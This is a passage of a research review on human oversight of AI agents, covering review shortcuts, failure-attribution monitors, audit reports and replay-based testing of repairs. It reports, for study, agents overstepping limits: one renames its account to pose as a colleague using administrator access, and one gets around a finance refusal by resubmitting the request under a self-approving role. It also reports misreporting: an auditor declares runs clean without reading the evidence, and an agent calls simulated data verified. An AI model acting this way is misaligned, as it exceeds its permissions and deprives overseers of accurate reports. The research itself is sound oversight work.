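In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers talked more about reviewing an agent's work afterwards than about any other form of oversight. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues in other teams would make decisions based on what they were told about the code. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

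Most reviews fell between these extremes, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to get through them. The best known is treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests were guaranteed to be complete. That is true, but all the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study passed the automatic checks. The same developer wanted people to review the tests and take full responsibility for them, so people would still have review work to do, but at an earlier stage.

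Several developers read the agent's plan and took it as a reliable account of what the agent then did. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." A plan is much shorter than a trace, and people who have helped write it will understand it well. But it can't contain anything the agent decided later. In the renamed-account run, a plan to ask Alex Turner for the repository's address and then copy the repository would have looked sensible.

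Developers also skimmed, looking at function names, the summary of changes or the agent's explanation of each step, and asked about anything that seemed odd. One checked whether the agent's actions matched the reasons it gave. This check can reveal an agent that did something other than what it claimed, but not one that consistently followed its own mistaken reasoning.

Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They had reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit". Another gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but it is weaker evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

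The amount of reading involved helps explain these shortcuts. Developers said that an agent's code was harder to follow than their own, and that they felt they had to review everything again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the developers mostly gave agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks probably make shortcuts more tempting.

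### Why some reports reassure and others help

In all three settings, people relied on signs that look much the same whether the work is right or wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants often said they had accepted a faulty answer because the agent's approach made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Dissanayake and colleagues' participants relied on passed checks, and the developers relied on plans and consistent explanations.

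How much a sign should change a reviewer's mind depends on how much more often it appears in faulty runs than in sound ones:

odds of a fault after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | faulty) / P(sign | sound)

Suppose that one run in ten is faulty, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of sound runs and 80% of faulty ones. Seeing a reasonable process then lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 9%. Now suppose the report mentions that the agent estimated a price it could not find, and that such notes appear in 40% of faulty runs and 5% of sound ones. Seeing that note raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 47%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer can learn more from one awkward detail than from a page of sensible steps.

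A passed check can be even less useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the correct programs and the ones with silent defects all passed, so passing did not distinguish them.

Participants' comments support pointing out assumptions and gaps in reports. Six of the 12 people in the study of the three summaries praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". People also wanted to know which alternatives the agent had passed over, which a list of the agent's actions would not show.

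Ticks seem to have the opposite effect. One participant complained that they made the interface seem "100% confident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that incorrect ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence in their last study. This is plausible but untested, because the new interface introduced ticks, assumptions, highlights and links together, and any of them could have made people more confident. Supporting evidence can also create misplaced confidence. A participant who accepted a faulty answer wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of", but the problem was the list of criteria, which nobody had checked.

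A list of assumptions can also reassure reviewers. One participant found the requirements and assumptions sensible and took this as a reason to believe the answer. Two others became suspicious when the list of assumptions was short, because they thought it must have left something out. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a short list can mean either that the task was simple or that the monitor did a poor job.

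For the renamed-account run, a specification would have shown red crosses for the missing repository and the server that never started, and a reviewer could hardly have overlooked those. But the agent kept reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner, so a list based on its own account might well have had a green tick beside "contacted Alex Turner". The rename was not part of the task, so it would have appeared only if the writer of the report had also listed changes that nobody asked for.

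A cautious design would therefore put unmet and unverified requirements first, and show a tick only where evidence from outside the agent's account supports it. One participant suggested a similar report that highlights unverified requirements and lists assumptions in order of importance. Nobody has yet compared such a report with an ordinary one.

### How far these results apply to audit reports

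These studies are limited as evidence about audit reports because no participant used one. Participants had no independent account of which step caused a failure, no suggested repair and no way to restart the agent from a saved state. A limited search for newer work found no experiment in which people judged a run of several hours from a full audit report. The summaries in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies were early designs that participants were seeing for the first time, and many found the last design hard to learn. Reviewers who use the same kind of report every day should become quicker with it, and perhaps better at noticing what it leaves out.

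The participants were also few and fairly similar. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested employees of one large company, and Dissanayake and colleagues tested people between 19 and 35, most of them intermediate programmers. Nobody faced consequences for accepting bad work. One programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if a task were serious.

Participants in the experiments probably also did better than reviewers would in ordinary work for other reasons. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last two studies and in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, between half and two thirds of the outputs contained a fault, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. They also judged one output at a time, in a single session. A reviewer who sees one serious fault a week, at the end of a busy day, will probably catch a smaller share of faults.

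The effect of longer runs is harder to predict. Many participants in the test of the new interface redid the task themselves with a web browser, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may have reduced the differences in the results. Reviewers can't redo a run that represents days of skilled work, so they depend much more on the report. A good report should therefore help them more than these studies suggest, and a misleading one should do more harm.

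## Finding the step that caused a failure

A risk attribution report should show reviewers which steps to examine. But "the step that caused the failure" has several meanings, and the step a monitor picks can be correct under one meaning and wrong under another.

### Four ways to say what went wrong

A report may identify the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure, or one of three other things. The *first error* is the earliest step where the run went wrong in a way that led to the failure. The *visible symptom* is the point at which an observer could see the failure. The *responsible component* is the agent, tool or other part of the system at fault. The table applies all four to the two failures in the renamed-account run.

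| | Server never started | Account renamed without permission |
|---|---|---|
| First error | decision to rename the account instead of searching the directory | the same decision |
| Decisive step | probably the message to Mike Chen | the edit that changed the name |
| Visible symptom | 81 turns of waiting | directory listing with two Alex Turners |
| Responsible component | the agent, and arguably the software that kept prompting it | the agent, and arguably the login that gave it administrator rights |

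Wang and colleagues identified the first error and the waiting. The other entries are judgements that another reader could dispute.

These differences affect the repair. A stall rule addresses only the symptom. A reviewer who sees only the component might replace the model but give the new one the same administrator login.

### How a monitor searches a trace

The simplest method is to give a model the whole trace and ask it which step was decisive. A model can also read the trace in order and stop at the first step that seems decisive, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining trace contains the error.

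Another approach is to work back from a bad result through the messages and tool results that it depended on. The auditor that Ma and colleagues built for teams of agents uses a graph of the agents, tools and documents in a run, with a link for each interaction. The auditor found all 44 planted failures both with and without a basic version of this graph, but with the graph it read 22% less text and finished 26% sooner.

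*SearchAuditor* combines three audits. The first reads the whole trace without a set procedure. The second takes each requirement in the question that the agent failed to support and looks for the decision where the agent first committed itself without checking that requirement. The third works out a plan for answering the question, then reads forward to find where the agent departed from that plan. The same model then reads all three reports and the passages around each proposed step, and judges between them. It can choose a step that only one report proposed if the evidence supports it.

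The test used 1,243 failed traces from eight models that search the web. The traces average about 65,000 tokens, which take nearly three and a half hours to read. The table gives results with GPT-5.5 as the auditor. The times and token counts come from a sample of 100 traces.

| Method | Exact step | Within the accepted range | Time per trace | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 38.3% | 51.9% | 39 seconds | 69,000 |
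| Step by step | 31.3% | 45.5% | 326 seconds | 859,000 |
| Repeated halving | 39.0% | 51.3% | 133 seconds | 203,000 |
| *SearchAuditor* | 44.9% | 58.7% | 214 seconds | 276,000 |

Reading step by step cost the most and did worst, perhaps because the model had to judge each step before seeing the later ones. The combined method did best, but it still named the wrong step more often than the right one. Only 32.3% of its audits named a step in the accepted range, identified the right type of cause and proposed a repair that met every requirement.

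Using different procedures for the three audits seems to help a little. On a sample of 300 traces, accuracy fell from 49% to 46% (nine fewer correct traces) when all three audits used the whole-trace method, and to 44% (fourteen fewer) when a fixed voting rule replaced the judge.

The answer key has weaknesses too. Claude Opus 4.6 first generated possible error locations. A single person then labelled each trace, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. The annotators also discarded failures in which several errors mattered about equally, but reviewers can't skip those failures.

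*SearchAuditor* also restarted failed runs of another model, Kimi K2.6, from the steps its auditor had chosen. With the suggested repairs, 17.4% of 213 failed runs reached the right answer, compared with 9.4% when the agent started over. A general instruction to reconsider, given at the same steps, rescued only 5.6%, so identifying the step was of little use to the agent without a specific repair.

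### Scores on Who&When and its successors

The best-known test of attribution is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Of the runs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and 126 come from teams that software assembled.

The strictest common score is step accuracy, the share of failures for which a monitor identifies the exact step labelled as the cause. Agent accuracy only requires the monitor to identify the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a monitor can identify the right agent but the wrong step, because an agent may act many times in one run.

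Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared published step accuracies with what a monitor would score if it always named the first, middle or last step without reading anything:

| Who&When runs | Result in the original study | Best fixed position | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed team | 8.8% | 12% (last step) | 28% |
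| Assembled teams | 25.5% | 16% (first step) | 52% |

Newer test sets are larger or cover different failures. Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed traces. Its developers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This gives much firmer evidence of the cause than a label added afterwards. *CatchBench* (2026) describes AgentErrorBench, which has 200 expert-annotated traces, and TraceElephant, which tests attribution with fuller records of each run.

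In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three models on 311 text-game runs from Who&When Pro. GPT-4.1 found the inserted error in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. On AFTraj, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro found 60.7% of 163 failures. These scores are higher than those on Who&When, but the text-game runs are only 30 steps long.

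Xu and Gao also tested GPT-4.1 on Aegis, where the task is to name every agent at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, it scored 50.0%, barely above the 49.2% earned by blaming every agent in every run. On a measure that gives credit only for naming the exact set of agents at fault, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%. A firm comparing monitors therefore needs to know how the test awards credit.

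### When a monitor can guess the answer

A monitor can sometimes score well without analyzing the run. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step as the cause was correct for 67%, 88% and 96% of failures in three sets from τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers.

Most of these agents could still have completed their task when they gave up. Naagarajan and Streif define a decisive step as one that puts the goal out of reach. They replayed runs and could confirm such a step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). For the rest, the answer key marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end of the run. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, naming the last step did little better than chance.

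By this definition, the missing server in the renamed-account run also has no decisive step, because the agent could still have written to the real Alex Turner after writing to Mike Chen. A report should have a way to record that no single action made the failure inevitable.

The high scores for the last step do not apply to every test. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, describe them as results on "existing suites", but the table above shows that no fixed position scores more than 16% on Who&When. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the best such score from a monitor's accuracy:

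lift = monitor's step accuracy − accuracy of the best fixed position

The best published systems have a lift of 16 points on the hand-designed team's runs and 36 points on the other runs, so they do more than guess positions. But on the three τ-bench sets, every method that Naagarajan and Streif tested had a negative lift.

A low score can also reflect a disagreement about definitions. Naagarajan and Streif used one model as a judge on a set of airline runs, and it matched 41% of the labels. When they told it to treat giving up as the decisive step, it matched 85%. It had probably interpreted many of the runs well enough but picked an earlier step as the cause.

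Inserted errors create another shortcut. In the text-game runs, the steps after an inserted error contain no reasoning, so a program that picks the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, these models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1, which was not trained on the runs, lost about four.

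The wording of inserted errors can also reveal them. On AFTraj, a simple classifier that used only the words of one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1's overall score of 50.3%. But on natural failures alone, the classifier found 20.0% and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. Firms should judge a monitor mainly by its results on natural failures, since its reviewers will face those.

### Where errors begin

Wang and colleagues looked for the first error in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In the Who&When runs, the first error came a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between that error and its symptom was 67% of the run's length. In a run of 100 steps, a reviewer who started at the symptom might have to go back 67 steps.

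In 37 of the 88 runs, the first error came before the step that human annotators had labelled decisive. Usually a plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the labelled step. The two steps were the same in 40 runs. In the other 11, the labelled step came first, mostly because the agents had fixed that mistake and then failed for another reason.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent checking gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An attribution report could quote such a passage next to the mistaken claim, so a reviewer wouldn't have to search the trace for it.

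Claude, a language model, annotated these traces, and no person repeated its work to measure agreement. The first error it identified was within one step of the human-labelled step in 59% of the Who&When runs, which is somewhat reassuring because Claude did not see the human labels. That comparison doesn't test whether Claude was right about the contrary evidence, but each record refers to particular steps, so readers can check it.

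The *SearchAuditor* traces support the point about evidence. In a quarter of those failures, the agent had retrieved text containing the right answer word for word. But the timing was different, with 46% of the critical steps in the last third of the run. The tasks and agents also differed, and the annotators were looking for the step at which the failure became established. Reviewers therefore can't rely on finding the cause in any particular part of a run.

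Wang and colleagues also used a text search, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, to find a problem with the Who&When labels. In 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-designed team, the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent directing the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of those 25 runs, the human labelers blamed a different agent, most often the one browsing the web. That agent may well have made a mistake, but a monitor could match the label without detecting the crash.

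### An auditor that finds more than the planted failures

Ma and colleagues tested their auditor, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 traces from five simulated office workflows, such as paying customers credits and passing on restricted information. Forty-four traces contained the type of failure planted in their workflow, but the auditor was not told which. It produced 99 valid reports and flagged all 44 failures.

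The model had to cite steps and exact quotations, and in 80 of its 81 findings every citation matched the trace. When the same model received only a short request for a free-text audit, this was true of 42 of 87 findings. The required format therefore made the findings much easier to check.

A report can be correctly formatted even if the auditor never looked at the evidence. Grok 4.20 Reasoning, used as the auditor, produced 97 validly formatted reports out of 100 but flagged only 18 of the 44 failures. Its trace shows that it requested evidence and declared runs clean before the evidence arrived. A reviewer who receives a report with no findings should be able to see what the auditor read.

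The auditor, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, reported 29 findings on 100 traces from other researchers' agents, all with citations that matched. In one run, a coding agent relayed predicted test output because it could not yet run the test. The planning agent mistook the prediction for a real result and declared the fix verified. Ma and colleagues did not score these audits against an answer key, so the results don't show how many failures the auditor missed.

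They then had a model repair each of the five workflows, starting from one finding in each, and ran every repaired workflow 20 times. The planted type of failure occurred in 3 of the 100 new runs. Comparing this with the 44 earlier failures would exaggerate the improvement, because Ma and colleagues chose traces so that nearly half contained a failure of this type.

A comparison with their main experiments is fairer, although those used ten models and the new runs used only one. Agents disclosed restricted information in 70 of 90 original runs and in none of the 20 runs after the repair, which is a convincing change. All three remaining failures were emails that misstated whether a discount had been approved. This error occurred in 25% of the original runs and 15% of the new ones, but with only 20 new runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

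The repair to contract reviews is also hard to judge because all 20 contracts in the test were defective. The repair correctly sent all of them to a person, but a rule that sent every contract to a person would have done equally well. The test therefore doesn't show whether sound contracts could still go through without being sent to a person.

### What the extra findings cost

The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 traces without the planted failure. After the repairs, it did so in 30 of the 97 runs where that failure had not occurred. Most of these findings seem to be real. A second model judged that the evidence supported every extra finding from the first set, and Ma and colleagues classed 28 of the 30 later findings as risks or operational failures.

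In one of those later cases, the repaired workflow kept a customer's credits within the company's limit, but an agent got around the finance department's refusal by resubmitting the request under another role that could approve its own payments.

Other findings matter much less. One was a second request for a discount that the approver had already granted, which added an exchange of messages. Another was a message to a customer with the wrong department's signature.

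Suppose that 1 run in 100 contains the failure a firm is most worried about, and that the auditor flags 59% of the other 99, the same rate as in the first set. The reviewer would get about 58 extra reports, which would take nearly ten hours to read at ten minutes each. Ordinary work might produce fewer extra reports, because Ma and colleagues designed their workflows to bring out failures.

Grouping findings by cause would be safer than dropping every finding outside a predefined list, which would save that time but hide the evaded refusal. In the first set, 16 of the 33 flagged traces came from the contract workflow, where information about who had reviewed a contract kept getting lost. A reviewer could treat these as one fault. Ranking the remaining findings by consequence would put the evaded refusal above the wrong signature.

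### What a reviewer should check

A program can check whether a cited passage exists, as in Ma and colleagues' system, and the reviewer should see any citation that fails this check.

Deciding whether the passage supports the claim requires judgement. For example, a report could cite the rename correctly but repeat the published mistake about whose account the agent renamed. Claims about cause also need evidence of a connection, because two quotations can show that an agent made a mistake and that the run later failed without showing that the mistake led to the failure.

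The reviewer should also ask whether another step would explain the failure equally well. Runs often have several faults. In TRAIL, another set of annotated traces, Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one marked error in 81% of 143 traces, with an average of about four. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent agent or workflow fault that contributed to the failure in 26 of their 95 runs. Canale and Soulis object that tests based on labels mark an equally good alternative as wrong. They instead change the chosen step and rerun the agent.

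Without rerunning the agent, a reviewer can still pick the most plausible alternative cause and ask whether the failure would remain if only the step identified in the report were corrected. If a report on the missing server gives the account rename as the cause, the alternative is the message to Mike Chen. The agent could still have written to the wrong person and waited, even if it had never renamed its account.

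## Deciding whether to accept a suggested repair

An audit report can correctly identify the step where an agent went wrong but suggest a poor repair. A reviewer who agrees with the diagnosis still has to decide whether to accept the repair, and the evidence they need depends on what it would change.

### Four kinds of repair

| Repair | Example for the renamed account | What the reviewer needs |
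|---|---|---|
| Replace one action | search the user directory instead of editing it | results of restarting the run with and without the replacement |
| Change an instruction or permission | bar edits to the directory | results on other tasks, including some that need such edits |
| Undo or compensate for an effect | restore the old name and explain the message to Mike Chen | the current state of the account, and who may change it |
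| Correct the output | report that nothing was copied and no server started | evidence for each corrected statement |

A reviewer can test a replacement action directly by restarting the failed run with it. A new instruction or permission affects every later run, so one successful restart is not enough to justify accepting it. An undo has to work under current conditions, which may have changed since the run ended. A corrected output helps whoever is waiting for it but doesn't prevent the next run from failing in the same way.

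The renamed-account run needs at least two of these repairs, an undo and a new permission.

### What to put in front of the reviewer

In computer networks, one wrong change can cause a large outage, so engineers have well-developed methods for approving changes. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and IT services, propose that people review a bundle instead of a chat transcript:

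R = (Δ, Pre, Checks, Canary, Rollback, Ptrs(E))

For the rule that bars edits to the user directory, the six items might be:

- *Change* (Δ): the agent's login can read the directory but not edit it.
- *Preconditions*: the task does not require any account changes.
- *Checks*: the agent can still look up a colleague, and an attempted edit fails.
- *Trial rollout* (Canary): the rule applies to a small share of runs first.
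- *Rollback*: if more runs get stuck than before, a named person restores the old permission.
- *Evidence pointers*: links to the actions on the administration page and to the listing with two Alex Turners.

The bundle is a proposed template, and Bilal and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee good approvals. They also say the agent should ask a question before proposing anything if two changes pass every check but would have different effects, because the checks don't show which one the operator wants. For example, a rule against all directory edits and a rule against name changes would both pass the checks above, but only the second would let an agent update a phone number.

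Some changes deserve more scrutiny than others. Bilal and colleagues suggest a simple score:

risk = α × reach + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Reach is how much the change could affect, novelty is how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and coverage is how well the tests exercise what the change alters. The firm has to choose the weights α, β and γ. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead sorts changes into tiers by impact, with new wording usually counted as low-impact and new permissions as high-impact. The tier determines the size and length of the trial, the level of approval, and who may reverse the change.

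A trial can easily be too small to reveal a rare fault. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic to a change for 24 to 48 hours. At 1,000 runs a day, a two-day trial on 5% of traffic would test the repair on 100 runs. If the repair caused a new fault in 1% of runs, there would be a 37% chance that the fault occurred in none of those 100.

Even with all six items filled in, a bundle may not show that the change would have prevented the failure.

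### Why a successful rerun proves little

Agents behave differently from run to run, so a failed task may succeed on a second attempt without any repair. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures on web tasks from three multi-agent systems. When they reran the tasks without repairing anything, the original failure came back in only 68% of the reruns.

Rerunning the whole task, with or without feedback on the failed answer, turned at most 6.9% of the failures into successes in three attempts. Most of the runs that escaped the original failure presumably failed in some other way, so a reviewer who checks only that the reported fault is gone could approve a useless repair.

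Luan and colleagues also built SymTrace, which, like Chawla and Koul's tool, replays a run from the record up to a chosen step and continues live from there. One repair at a suspicious step rescued 108 of the failures (20.1%), compared with 37 for the best whole-task method. This is good evidence for repairing a run locally. But restarting in the middle also preserves the earlier work, which could help even without a repair. Isolating the repair's effect requires restarting from the same step without it.

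### How ReplayRCA scores a repair

ReplayRCA, the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, makes this comparison for every repair. Software restores the environment to its state just before a chosen step, carries out a replacement action, and lets the same agent continue. It does this five times. It also restores the same state five times and repeats the agent's original action, which serves as a placebo. The score, called causal repair, is

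success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

In symbols, for a replacement a′ at step t,

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

where aₜ is the original action, k = 5, and Y is 1 if the continued run completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations with the replacement and one of five without it, the score is 80% − 20% = +60 points. Someone who saw only the four successes would give the repair too much credit.

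In one of the benchmark's failures, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries sent an incomplete email. Thirteen models each suggested a repair:

| Replacement action | Models | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a better email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up an order nine steps earlier | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
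| Look up a different order at that earlier step | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change the amount of a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The suggested refund made things worse. When the agent kept its original refund and wrote a new email, it succeeded three times out of five. A reviewer should see both success rates and the score, because two quite different repairs scored +60 and one still left the agent failing two times in five.

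Five continuations are also too few to judge a single repair. If a repair made no difference and five of the ten continuations succeeded, at least four of those five successes would still come from the repaired continuations about 10% of the time by chance.

### What 13 models could repair

The benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop. Agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock, and a program checks that the final refunds, stock levels and emails are exactly right. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures where a retry was unlikely to succeed by chance. In each case, the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts and had succeeded at most once in five restarts from its first irreversible action.

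Each model was given the whole trace, which averaged about 14,300 tokens, and told that the run had failed but not why. It then had to name one step and one replacement action. The software removed any explanatory text from the action, so the model couldn't pass instructions to the agent.

Grok 4.7 scored highest at +51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from +40 to +63, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest at +32.3. But none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is not reliable. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained 15 points when Canale and Soulis raised its setting. There were five failures that no model repaired, and some of them may involve several independent mistakes that one action can't fix.

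The placebo mattered even for these persistent failures. In the placebo runs, the software repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without that comparison, a repair that changed nothing would have seemed to work at about the same rate.

A monitor with a good average score can still make a poor suggestion in a particular case. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, its overall scores were similar (+37.1 and +33.5), but it chose the same step only 74% of the time, and its scores on individual failures differed by an average of 21 points. Before approving an important repair, a reviewer could ask the monitor for a second diagnosis and compare the two.

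A repair can also work without addressing the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can rescue the run, and either is enough for the customer. But a reviewer who wants to prevent the mistake next time needs to know that the agent skipped the policy at step 5.

### A strong diagnoser that was a weak supervisor

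ReplayRCA also has a live track, in which a model supervises a run without access to its outcome. Before every irreversible action, the model receives the run so far and the action the agent is about to take. It can allow the action or replace it, but can intervene only once per run. Canale and Soulis mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that would have succeeded, and subtracted five points for each intervention.

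Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest net score of the five supervisors (+29.1), followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (+27.5), a small model that anyone can download. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest (+18.1), even though it was among the better models at repairing finished runs. The table compares scores on the 62 failures, excluding the penalty for intervening, for the four models that were tested in both tracks.

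| Model | After the failure | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol has a statistically significant gap (14.5 points, *p* = 0.002). The model tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. An agent can read the right document and still make the same mistake later. It is unclear whether other models have a similar gap, but a firm shouldn't choose a live supervisor only because it explains finished failures well.

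ReplayRCA tests only models, so it doesn't show whether a human reviewer would recognise a good repair. It is a preprint about one simulated office, and 41 of the 62 failures came from agents running on the same small model. The scoring method should be more widely useful than the scores, if developers can restore the environment and check the result automatically.

### Other ways to test a repair by replay

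Some high reported repair rates come from studies with weaker controls. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) treats a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of three proposed replacements leads to success. It reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but does not compare the replacements with the original action.

CausalFlow tested its repairs on the programming benchmark by running the changed code. On the other three benchmarks, which supplied 354 of the 555 repairs, it didn't carry out the repairs but used a model to predict the outcome. On the programming benchmark, a simpler method called Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, repaired 80.3% of its failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow. But CausalFlow made smaller edits, which are easier to review.

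*DoVer* (2025) tests a suspected cause by changing a plan or message and resuming the run. REFLECT inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that REFLECT's developers also tried placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step. Placebos were therefore in use before ReplayRCA, but Canale and Soulis say they know of no earlier method that scores every repair against a placebo at the same step.

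A placebo can't correct for a badly restored environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restored copies of a state could match each other exactly and still differ from the original run, because the saved state didn't include the position in a sequence of random numbers. ReplayRCA guards against this by checking that every result recorded before the replacement action recurs exactly. A reviewer should look for a similar check in the bundle.

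### When a repair breaks other runs

Suppose 1 run in 100 has a certain fault. A new instruction removes the fault every time, but spoils 2% of the runs that would have gone well. In 1,000 runs, it fixes 10 and spoils about 20. Replaying only the failed runs would show every fault fixed and none of the spoiled runs.

Dechtiar and colleagues counted how often their contract system, which revises its own answers, turned a wrong answer into a right one (a repair) or a right answer into a wrong one (a regression). When repairs and regressions cancel out, overall accuracy stays flat and the revisions seem to have no effect. After they used the audit to change the system, its regression rate fell from 5.3% to 0.9% on one set of contracts and from 4.4% to 1.2% on another.

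Developers can test for regressions before releasing a change. *Inventory-Grounded Policy-Level Optimization for Training-Free AI Search* (2026) describes a search system in which a new guideline must fix the queries that prompted it. It must also pass tests on background queries and a fixed regression set, with the same random seeds for the old and new versions. *Self-Harness* (2026) tests each change on tasks hidden from the model that proposed it, so the model can't tailor the change to those tasks.

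A repair can also be too narrow. A rule that forbids renaming an account to "Alex Turner" would prevent the failure in the recorded run, but an agent looking for someone else could still rename an account to that person's name. *TactiNavi* (2026), a system that coaches game players, holds back corrections tied to particular names, cases or wording. When it accepts a correction, it stores the supporting evidence and the previous version so developers can reverse the change.

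### When the agent reacts to the repair

Some repairs add a checkpoint where software can block an action. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how far old records can predict the effects of such a change. A monitor scored the risk of each command from a coding agent, and a proposed gate would refuse risky commands and let the agent try something else. The records came from 7,200 runs in which every command went ahead, so they didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal.

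To be approved, a gate had to keep harmful runs to at most 25% and let at least 37% of runs succeed. Based on the records alone, the share of harmful runs could be 24% to 35% with the first gate and 10% to 45% with the second. Both ranges include the 25% limit, so the researchers used saved states to restart only the runs that each gate would have interrupted. They estimated that 27.9% of runs would be harmful with the first gate and 15.8% with the second, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests. They could therefore reject the first gate and approve the second, the same decisions the live results supported.

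Replay's prediction held in these tests when the agent didn't know about the gate beforehand. When the prompt announced a gate, 181 of 400 runs ended in an abort, more than replay had predicted. A repair that adds both a checkpoint and an instruction about it therefore needs testing with the instruction in place.

Replay also did not help Zhao and colleagues assess a change of model. A new model reproduced none of 99 recorded runs, so they would have needed new runs. They used agents from one model family in two simulated settings, and other agents may react differently to an announced gate.

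The rule against directory edits raises the same difficulty, because a recording of the original run can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. The agent might search the directory, as desired, or it might look for another way to pose as Alex Turner.

### Whether a ready-made repair helps the reviewer think

A suggested repair gives the reviewer something concrete to test. It can also distract from the diagnosis, because a reviewer who sees that the change works may not ask whether it removes the right fault. Most of the evidence on how people handle such suggestions comes from software development.

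Experienced developers don't accept every suggested fix. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) reports interviews with nine developers at Google, where a tool called FlowAgent suggests fixes without being asked. Three said the fixes were sometimes irrelevant or wrong. Several sometimes used a suggestion as a draft and typed a slightly different version themselves. The developers presumably knew their code well, and the interviews don't show how many wrong fixes they accepted.

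People with less knowledge have more trouble deciding whether to accept a repair. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described accepting AI output that they couldn't fully process. When AI got them unstuck, their own understanding rarely caught up, and they often came to rely on AI more. A reviewer who accepts a repair just to clear a blocked run could likewise come to rely more on AI without understanding the repair.

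Professional habits may not prevent this. In the survey *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verified AI-generated code, but 64.2% named reduced understanding of the code as a problem. More respondents relied on manual review (78.1%) than on automated tests (46.0%). The survey did not measure whether these checks found faults.

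Formal approval is just as hard to interpret. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a system that helps programmers review their own code changes and has them attest that the changes are correct. The changes then go through a shortened process, or a colleague reviews them later. The developers tracked how many people used the system, but the rollout was not a randomised experiment, so it can't show whether reviews became better or worse.

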